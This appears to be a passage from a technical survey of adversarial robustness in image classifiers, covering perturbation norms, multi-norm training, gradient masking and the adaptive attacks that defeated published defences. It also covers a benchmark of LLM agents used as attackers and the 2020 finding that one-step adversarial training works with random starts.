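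Poor accuracy at 16/255 doesn't refute a claim of robustness at 8/255. If the perturbations are large enough, no classifier can do well. When two images from different classes differ by at most 2ε in every value, an attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them. The network gives that image a single label, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two. On MNIST, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues made this point about an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

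High accuracy at such a limit is therefore a sign of a weak attack. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.5 and measured 80% accuracy under the attack they had used in training. With 1,000 smaller steps, accuracy fell to 30%. When they followed the gradient instead of its sign, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%.

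At smaller limits it is harder to tell whether a task is impossible or the training has failed. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the MNIST network at a range of limits. At 0.3 it classified 91.1% of attacked digits correctly, but at 0.4 it classified only 11.35% correctly, attacked or not. Exactly 11.35% of the digits in the MNIST test set are ones, so the network was presumably answering "1" every time. Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 was the largest limit at which this training works. Shaeiri and colleagues showed that the starting weights were the problem. When they took a network already trained at 0.3 and continued training it at 0.4, it reached 90% accuracy under attack at the new limit and 98% on clean digits.

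On CIFAR-10 the same method helped less:

| Training limit | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

A limit of 16/255 still seems a reasonable test on CIFAR-10, since training for it nearly doubles accuracy at that limit, though it lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. At 32/255, even the network trained for that limit did little better than guessing, and changes of that size may also alter what people see.

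### Changing the norm

Mądry and colleagues also tested their MNIST network with ℓ2 attacks and reported quite good accuracy even at an ℓ2 limit of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse people. Later attacks showed that they had greatly overestimated the network's ℓ2 robustness.

Sharma and Chen used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds a term β‖δ‖₁ to the quantity that the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises, favouring changes concentrated in a few pixels. They made their images on three undefended networks and then tested them on the defended one. With one setting, the defended network misclassified 94.5% of the images, at an average ℓ1 norm of 34. That is as much change as turning 34 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white. PGD images transferred about as well only at ε = 0.8, with an average ℓ1 norm of 270 and obvious noise throughout. The EAD images broke the rules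 of Mądry and colleagues' public challenge, since their most-changed pixel moved by 0.97 on average, against a limit of 0.3. Sharma and Chen argued that this limit was unrealistic, because a few large changes can be less visible than many small ones.

Schott and colleagues attacked the defended network directly with many methods and kept the best result for each digit image. They also measured perturbations by the number of pixels changed (ℓ0). Their rival classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), has a separate generative model for each of the ten digits and picks the digit whose model best reproduces the image. A binary version first rounds every pixel to black or white.

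| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| PGD-trained at ℓ∞ 0.3 | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

PGD training gave some protection under ℓ2 but made the network more fragile under ℓ0. Changing only four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the digits, compared with nine for the ordinary network. ABS showed the opposite pattern. It did not extend easily to photographs, and a preliminary version correctly classified only 54% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

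The original ℓ2 results looked good because of the choice of attack. An iterative gradient attack left the PGD-trained network with 88% accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted classes and not its gradients, cut this to 37%. The network's threshold filters have a gradient of zero at dark pixels, so a gradient attack cannot detect that brightening one of those pixels enough would change a filter's output. This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients do not lead an attack to them.

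Liu and colleagues' results show a similar weakness on CIFAR-10, this time with ordinary gradient attacks. Against the network trained at ℓ∞ 8/255, PGD succeeded on 71.1% of images with an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 and on 92.2% with a limit of 1.5. Under the ℓ∞ limit it succeeded on only 56.6%, even though changing every pixel value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. The ℓ2 attack succeeds more often with a smaller ℓ2 norm because it can concentrate the change on the pixels that most affect the network's output.

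### Rotations, distortions and colours

Some changes look small to a person but are large in every norm. For example, moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change nearly all its pixel values. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives an early demonstration. It reports that rotating a digit by 20° before a gradient attack was enough to evade Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network.

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used only rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. The attack tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. People would notice a 30° tilt but still recognise most of the objects.

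Gradient attacks did much worse than this exhaustive search, even though they had only three numbers to adjust. The loss has many poor local maxima as a function of angle and position, and the attack gets stuck in them. Mądry and colleagues' finding that PGD runs end at similar losses therefore doesn't hold for rotations. For training, Engstrom and colleagues replaced the gradient attack with ten random transformations of each image and kept the worst. This training, combined with a majority vote over several transformed copies at test time, raised worst-case ImageNet accuracy to 56%, compared with 34% for a network trained on random rotations and shifts. They also found that ℓ∞ robustness does not imply spatial robustness, and that combining the two kinds of attack lowers accuracy further.

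In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) introduced ReColorAdv, an attack that applies a single function to every pixel's colour, so all pixels of the same red become the same slightly different red. Because this preserves shading and edges, colours can change by more than 8/255 without looking odd. Like Daniel Kang and colleagues before them, Laidlaw and Feizi tested how well training on one kind of change protects against another. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, on colour changes, and on smooth distortions that shift pixels slightly. They also tested a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

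| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | Colour | Distortion | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 84.8% | 30.6% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| Colour | 88.7% | 5.7% | 45.8% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Distortion | 82.7% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| All three at once | 88.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 84.4% | 53.6% | 59.2% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

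The ℓ∞-trained network resisted colour changes better than the network trained on them. Protection can therefore extend beyond the changes used in training, but training on colours or distortions gave almost no ℓ∞ robustness. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports the same asymmetry across 21 attacks. Training against ℓp attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, while training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce ℓp robustness.

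Combining all three kinds of change defeats every network in the table on at least 94% of images. The attacker can use the full allowance for each kind in this test, so the combined set of allowed changes is much larger than any one of the three. Laidlaw and Feizi justify such combinations using LPIPS, a measure of image similarity that correlates with human judgement. They found that adding colour changes to ℓ∞ changes increased distortion only slightly by this measure, and sometimes reduced it.

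### A provable conflict between norms

Training on several kinds of perturbation at once can't always make a classifier robust to all of them. Tramèr and Boneh proved this using a simple artificial task in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019).

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with a fixed probability of at least one half and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. A single weak feature carries almost no information about y, but the sign of the sum of all d weak features can predict y accurately. For example, if d = 3,072 and α = 2, then η is 0.036 and the sign of the sum matches y 97.7% of the time.

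An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 2η, or 0.072 in the example, can shift every weak feature by −2ηy, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. This attacker cannot flip x₀, because that takes a change of 2. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can flip x₀ but cannot shift all the weak features, which would take a total change of 222. A classifier that relies on x₀ is therefore robust to the ℓ∞ attack but fails under the ℓ1 attack, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the weak features.

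A classifier that combines the two kinds of feature does no better either. An input of class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack has the same distribution as an input of class −1 after the ℓ1 attack, because in both, x₀ follows the distribution of class +1 and the weak features follow that of class −1. If the classifier answers +1 with probability q on such inputs, its error rate is 1 − q on the first and q on the second, and these add up to 1. The same holds with the classes swapped. Averaged over both attacks, the error rate is therefore at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

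Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and rotations. In their proof, the spatial attacker hides x₀ among the weak features by moving it to one of N positions. They add that real images are far more complex than this task, so the proof does not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

### Training for several kinds of change

For real images, Tramèr and Boneh attacked every training image separately with each type of perturbation. Their "max" method trains on the attacked version with the highest loss, and their "avg" method trains on all of them. Success is then measured by union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack in the set.

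They first needed a faster ℓ1 attack. Ordinary PGD is slow under an ℓ1 limit because the step that most increases the linear approximation of the loss changes only one pixel. Their replacement, SLIDE, changes all the entries with the largest gradients by equal amounts and then projects back inside the limit.

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, networks trained to resist several kinds of perturbation usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for each kind separately. Training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together on MNIST gave much worse results. The network seemed robust to gradient attacks in all three norms, but its accuracy fell to 52% under gradient-free attacks. Training against ℓ∞ had again produced features that masked the gradient for the other norms, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training were too weak to correct this.

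Even union accuracy leaves out attacks that mix changes, such as half the ℓ∞ allowance with half the allowed rotation. Mixing two norms does not strengthen an attack on a linear classifier. If a full change in one norm lowers the true class's margin by A and a full change in the other lowers it by B, a mixture using a fraction β of the first allowance and 1 − β of the second lowers it by at most βA + (1 − β)B, which never exceeds the larger of A and B. Mixing norms did not strengthen attacks on Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks either, but mixtures of ℓ∞ changes and rotations were stronger than either alone, both in theory and on trained networks.

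Networks built for a single norm still do poorly on this broader test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard across several norms and found their worst-case robustness well below their average. It also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark of 16 networks and nine attacks at 20 strengths, on which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

Recent training methods have made modest progress. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on second-order statistics of the network's weights, reports the best union accuracy so far for a small CIFAR-10 network at two sets of limits. The wider set is 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. At these limits, the union accuracy of Liu and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained ResNet-34 is at most 7.8%, its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack alone.

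*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks taken from a curve through weight space and chooses among them for each image. It raised union accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 18.23%, from 15.86% for the better of two earlier multi-norm methods. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, union accuracy rose from 37.52% to 39.65%, with 73.58% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the network classified 28.40% of images correctly under ℓ1 attack alone, so about 10% of images were classified correctly under that attack but misclassified under ℓ2 or ℓ∞. These gains are over other multi-norm methods. Tramèr and Boneh's 5 to 10 points remains a useful guide to the accuracy lost relative to training on one norm, although it comes from much older networks.

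## Defences that hid the gradient, and attacks adapted to them (2018 onwards)

Gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks, arose by accident in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. In many other defences it follows from the design, whether or not the designers intended it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested the defences in nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients.

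### How a design can break the gradient

Some defences process the image with a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A value of 0.43 becomes 0.4 and still does after a slight change, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker with a limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) can still raise 0.43 to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. The classifier's input then changes by 0.1, more than three times the limit.

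Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Backpropagation runs a network forwards to compute its output and then backwards to compute the gradient. BPDA keeps the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the troublesome step with a similar function that has a derivative. If the output of a preprocessing step g is close to its input, the replacement can simply be the identity function:

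gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.4 and uses it to change the original value of 0.43. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Making the replacement on both the forward and backward passes is simpler, but it worked far less well on one of the defences and not at all on another.

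Other defences change the image or the network at random each time they classify, so a single gradient depends on one random draw. Suppose one entry of the average gradient is 0.01, and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single draw has the correct sign only 58% of the time, compared with 98% for an average over 100 draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this averaging at every step of the attack. It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off random units in the network.

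A third group of defences "purifies" the image with a long loop of computation, g, before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by some factor at each round of the loop. A factor of 0.5 over 50 rounds shrinks the gradient to less than a trillionth of its size, and a factor of 1.5 makes it several hundred million times larger. Attackers avoid this problem by reparameterisation. They write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and search over z. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

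### What remained of the 2018 defences

The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits that the defences' own designers had chosen. The table gives the four with a clear earlier figure, next to PGD training:

| Defence | Dataset | Earlier accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
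| Image transformations such as compression and patching | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Reparameterisation gave adversarial examples that would defeat a perfect version of this defence. The real version only approximates the closest digit, and its errors made the attack fail. An attack using BPDA succeeded on 45% of digits. BPDA also defeated PixelDefend, so in practice it worked better than reparameterisation against long loops.

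Purification has since returned in a stronger form that uses diffusion models to clean each image through many random steps. According to Talluri, its apparent robustness collapsed in 2025 when Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

PGD training showed none of the usual signs of gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower its accuracy below the originally reported figure. The other defence that held up, cascade adversarial training, also trains the network on attacked images. Its reported accuracy was much lower, about 16% at a perturbation limit of 0.015, where PGD training gives over 70%.

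Adding a masking defence to adversarial training could make a network less robust. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported 80% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031 for an adversarially trained version, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD training alone. The attack used in training was too weak against the encoding, so the network had learned to resist only weak attacks.

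### Adversarial logit pairing

Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had worked on the early gradient attacks, proposed a defence with Harini Kannan in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). It contains no rounding, randomness or purification, and stays much closer to PGD training. The network sees each training image in a clean and an attacked version, and an extra term in the loss penalises differences between the two sets of logits:

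L(θ, x, y) + λ · D(z(x), z(x + δ))

Here D is a distance between logits and λ sets its weight. Kannan et al. reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a limit of 16/255, four times the usual one, compared with 1.5% for PGD training. They used a targeted attack, in which the attacker tries to make the network output one randomly chosen wrong class. This is a lenient test of a defence because, with 1,000 classes, causing a particular error is harder than causing any error.

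In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the published test code on the published network and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping earlier if it converged. The network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer on 98.6% of images and classified only 0.6% correctly. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

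Since the original test was already targeted, the extra steps probably account for most of the difference. Plots of the loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss lower and bumpier close to the image, so gradient steps made slow progress and the attack needed more of them. It took longer than on an ordinary network but still succeeded. Slowing an attack down doesn't remove the adversarial examples, so it doesn't make a network more robust, as Athalye and colleagues had already argued.

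The training objective also departs from the min–max objective by including the loss on clean images and using targeted attacks, which are not designed to maximise the true class's loss. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out both differences but did not test how much each contributed to the failure. Kannan and her co-authors accepted the result for the published network but said their own figures came from other, unreleased networks.

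### Thirteen defences with better tests

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included one. To see whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and found better attacks on all of them. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. Six of the CIFAR-10 results show how much the outcomes varied:

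| Defence | ℓ∞ limit | Original attacks | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

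Every defence in the lower half of the table kept some robustness, but adversarial training probably deserves the credit. Mixup inference blends each image with random other images before classifying it. The adversarially trained network underneath had 42.5% accuracy under attack without any blending, so the defence added at most a point or so. ME-Net drops random pixels and reconstructs the image. At 32%, it did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives the same type of network over 40%. (A version of ME-Net without adversarial training kept 15%, which is more than an ordinary network would.)

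Tramèr and colleagues needed no new attack techniques. They first read the defence's paper and code to find reasons why the original attack might have failed. They then run something close to plain gradient descent on the whole defence and add complexity only where that fails. If the defence relies mostly on one component, they attack that component.

The ensemble diversity defence lost most of its apparent robustness when attacked using PGD with better settings. The defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and its designers had tested it against PGD with ten small steps. Making the steps three times larger reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps then reduced it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250, and running the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, repeated a few times on the remaining images, brought accuracy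 to 0%. It starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves toward the original along the edge of the misclassified region.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so even tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. The gradient at any one point is therefore valid only until the next jump. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image gave a direction that PGD could follow.

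Asymmetrical adversarial training uses a detector for each class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers' attack maximised a loss equal to the highest score among the wrong classes. This loss can increase without changing the prediction, for example when every detector's score rises by the same amount. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because a higher value does not always mean a more successful attack. They instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the highest score among the other classes, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

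Several of the thirteen defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. One measures how much an image's logits change when noise is added, and its designers reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. PGD usually makes the network abnormally confident in a wrong answer, which the detector flags. The new attack instead made the image's logits, averaged over the noise, match those of an ordinary image from another class. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of its images.

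Tramèr and colleagues concluded from these cases that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that has since become the standard test, had been tried on four of the same defences. On two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-made attacks succeeded completely.

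### Signs that the gradients are masked

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms. Each of them should be impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the attack is working properly:

| Symptom | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can correct its course and should do at least as well |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker has the same information and more |
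| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | Random directions rarely cause errors |
| An attack with no size limit fails on some images | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| A larger limit does not raise the success rate | The larger set contains every change in the smaller one |

Thermometer encoding showed the second symptom in its designers' own results. Adversarial images made on a separate network cut the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. The error-correcting codes defence still had nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn every image grey, so true accuracy can be at most 10%. The designers had cited the decline in accuracy as the limit grew, shown in the same results, as evidence against gradient masking.

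Tramèr and colleagues found further signs of weak attacks when they re-tested defences in 2020. One attack, meant to be adapted to an adversarially trained Mixup network, did little better than an attack that ignored the defence, which suggests that it was badly adapted. In another paper, PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with the cross-entropy loss and on over 32% with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues expected a gap of a few percentage points at most. They found that the attack code stepped along the raw gradient instead of its sign, so it barely changed the image when the network was confident.

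The absence of these symptoms does not establish robustness. They are most useful for identifying a test that needs more work.

### A front end that resisted the standard gradient attacks

Masking can also appear in a network with no obvious cause. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small convolutional network in front of an ordinary classifier. This front end is fully differentiable and has a shortcut connection that carries the image past its layers, which normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on PGD images, with a very small learning rate, for at most one pass through the data.

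Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 91%, and accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts was 88%. Under AutoAttack's gradient attacks it was 75%, higher than the best network on RobustBench at the time achieved under the full AutoAttack. But Square, the only attack in AutoAttack that uses no gradients, cut accuracy to 1%. BPDA cut it to 0% using gradients from the classifier alone, which was possible because the front end hardly changes the image.

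The full AutoAttack would therefore have shown that this network was vulnerable. To defeat Square as well, Boytsov and colleagues combined three such networks and picked one at random for every query. Square compares the network's outputs before and after a trial change, so random switching probably makes its comparisons unreliable. When the underlying classifiers were lightly adversarially trained, at 2/255, the random combination had 90.8% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack adapted to randomness. Adversarial images made on the classifiers without their front ends reduced its accuracy to 18.2%.

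These figures come from 500 images and have margins of error of up to about four points, which are small compared with a gap of 70 points. RobustBench does not accept randomised networks, so such a defence could not top its list. However, anyone can run AutoAttack on a randomised network, and Boytsov and colleagues say that doing so had misled them.

Comparing black-box and white-box attacks would have given a clear warning here. PGD with gradients estimated from the network's outputs cut the single network's accuracy to 5%, compared with 88% under normal PGD. On a conventionally adversarially trained ResNet-18, the attack with real gradients was stronger, as usual, and cut accuracy to 42%, compared with 53% under estimated gradients.

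### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported that its defence reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 result was comparable to the top three networks on RobustBench, and the CIFAR-100 result was about five points above the best network there.

Their network receives each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, small shifts and colour changes. They also attach a classifier to each of several intermediate layers. An attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves the earlier layers' classifiers predicting "dog", so the network combines the layers' predictions.

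A plain average of the layers' scores would let one very confident layer determine the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's alternative, CrossMax, first shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero. It then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across layers is zero, and finally takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class. The layer that supplies this score can change as the attack proceeds, which they intended as an obstacle to attackers.

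Besides the accuracy figures, Fort and Lakshminarayanan pointed out that attacks on their network often produced changes that people could recognise, such as features of the target class. The same is true of adversarially trained networks, and they hypothesised that a network whose attacks usually look meaningful to people will also be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested this with networks trained from the published code. First they checked the original attack by altering the last layer of a network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of images, so it was too weak to support the original claims. They then built a stronger attack in stages:

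| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The testers replaced CrossMax in a copy of the network, made adversarial images using that copy, and classified them with the original network. Accuracy fell by about 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, which shows that CrossMax had prevented attacks from finding images that fool the original network. Combining this attack with a second one gave a final accuracy of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

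The test covered only 100 images per dataset, which gives a sampling error of about three points. It also started from 62% on CIFAR-10, because the larger networks behind the claimed 72% were not public. Despite these limitations, the claim of near-record robustness for the published method does not hold. The network also had recognisable changes but still failed on most images, which counts against using such changes as evidence of robustness.

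The attackers had also made a serious mistake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the first version of the re-test had used changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit, because the code ran several attacks in a row and measured each change from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. Zhang and colleagues thanked Fort for finding the error and published the corrected figures above. They now save the attacked images to disk and check them with a separate program. Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" under a correct attack. This is compatible with the 11% figure, though that figure is far from what he and Lakshminarayanan first reported.

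### AI agents as attackers

Hand-made attacks take expert time, and researchers publish new defences faster than experts re-test them. A language model that can read code and revise its own attack might do some of this work, unlike the fixed tools that Tramèr and colleagues had ruled out. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) measured how well such agents did.

They searched about 612,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code, and managed to run 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use the same ideas in short, clean code. The agent receives the code, a limit on perturbation size and 1,000 images, and must return adversarial versions of the images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the clean images.

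By that standard, some defences may be unbreakable, so even an ideal attacker probably could not achieve a perfect score. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD, would narrowly avoid counting as broken.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested on real code, the agent ran 31 of the 51 defence implementations, made 22 differentiable, completed the FGSM stage for 13, and extended the attack to PGD for 11, breaking 21% of the real defences. Most of its failures occurred in the first two stages, before it tried an attack.

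Old software caused many of the failures. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures involved gradient masking. In one case the agent gave a non-differentiable step a made-up gradient that added up the pixel values, which satisfied the requirement for a gradient but was useless for an attack. When the gradients were masked and PGD made no progress, the agent never correctly identified a fix.

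The course exercises were much easier to break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only six or nine of the 51 real implementations (the paper gives both figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises. Giving the agent the defence's paper did not help, and adding a published attack on the same defence made no significant difference. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

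These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to newer models. Carlini and colleagues' agent most often got stuck on programming, and they noted that scores on a standard programming benchmark had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year.

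## One-step training and its sudden collapse under PGD (2020)

Nearly all the extra computation in PGD training comes from the attack. Training on FGSM images reduces this, adding one gradient computation to each weight update where ten-step PGD adds ten. But the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images had 0.0% accuracy under PGD, and work on ImageNet from around the same time helps to explain why.

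### Label leaking

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on ImageNet, replacing half the images in every batch with versions attacked in one step. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the attack made images easier to classify: the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images attacked at 8/255.

They called this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label and applies one simple transformation, so the pattern it adds carries information about the label. A network can learn to recognise such patterns in training. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label. It also vanished when the attack took many steps, presumably because the resulting patterns are harder to predict.

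To prevent label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues trained on single steps toward the least likely class instead. Accuracy under that attack at 8/255 rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But the training gave almost no protection against the many-step version of the attack, under which accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network.

### A low loss without robustness

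One-step training minimises the loss on FGSM images. The aim is a network whose loss no allowed change to an image can raise much, but the loss on FGSM images can also be low because the loss curves so sharply near each image that FGSM finds a change that raises it only a little. The weights determine the gradient that FGSM follows, so training can weaken the attack instead of making the network robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* calls this outcome a degenerate minimum and gives evidence of it in Kurakin and colleagues' network.

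On an ordinary Inception v3, a one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On the adversarially trained version, it reached only 7%. The trained network's gradients were larger than normal, so the loss was not flat near the images. They were less useful for attacking other networks: an ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the images made with them, compared with 39.2% of those made on an ordinary Inception v3.

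A small change to the attack raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% at a size limit of 16/256. The new version uses half of the limit for a random step and the other half for a gradient step from there. Two gradient steps raised the error rate only to 58.3%, so a random first step was more useful than one that followed the gradient at the original image.

The paper's remedy is to generate some of the adversarial training images on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot distort. This improved robustness to adversarial images generated on other networks, but not to iterative white-box attacks.

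### Random starts make one-step training work

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got much better results by starting FGSM from a random point. Their training attack is in effect PGD with a single step of 1.25ε. The idea came from Ali Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training, which uses the same backward pass to update both the image and the weights. It starts the attack on each batch from the previous batch's perturbation, and Wong and colleagues suspected that most of the benefit came from starting with a nonzero perturbation.

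They trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
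| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

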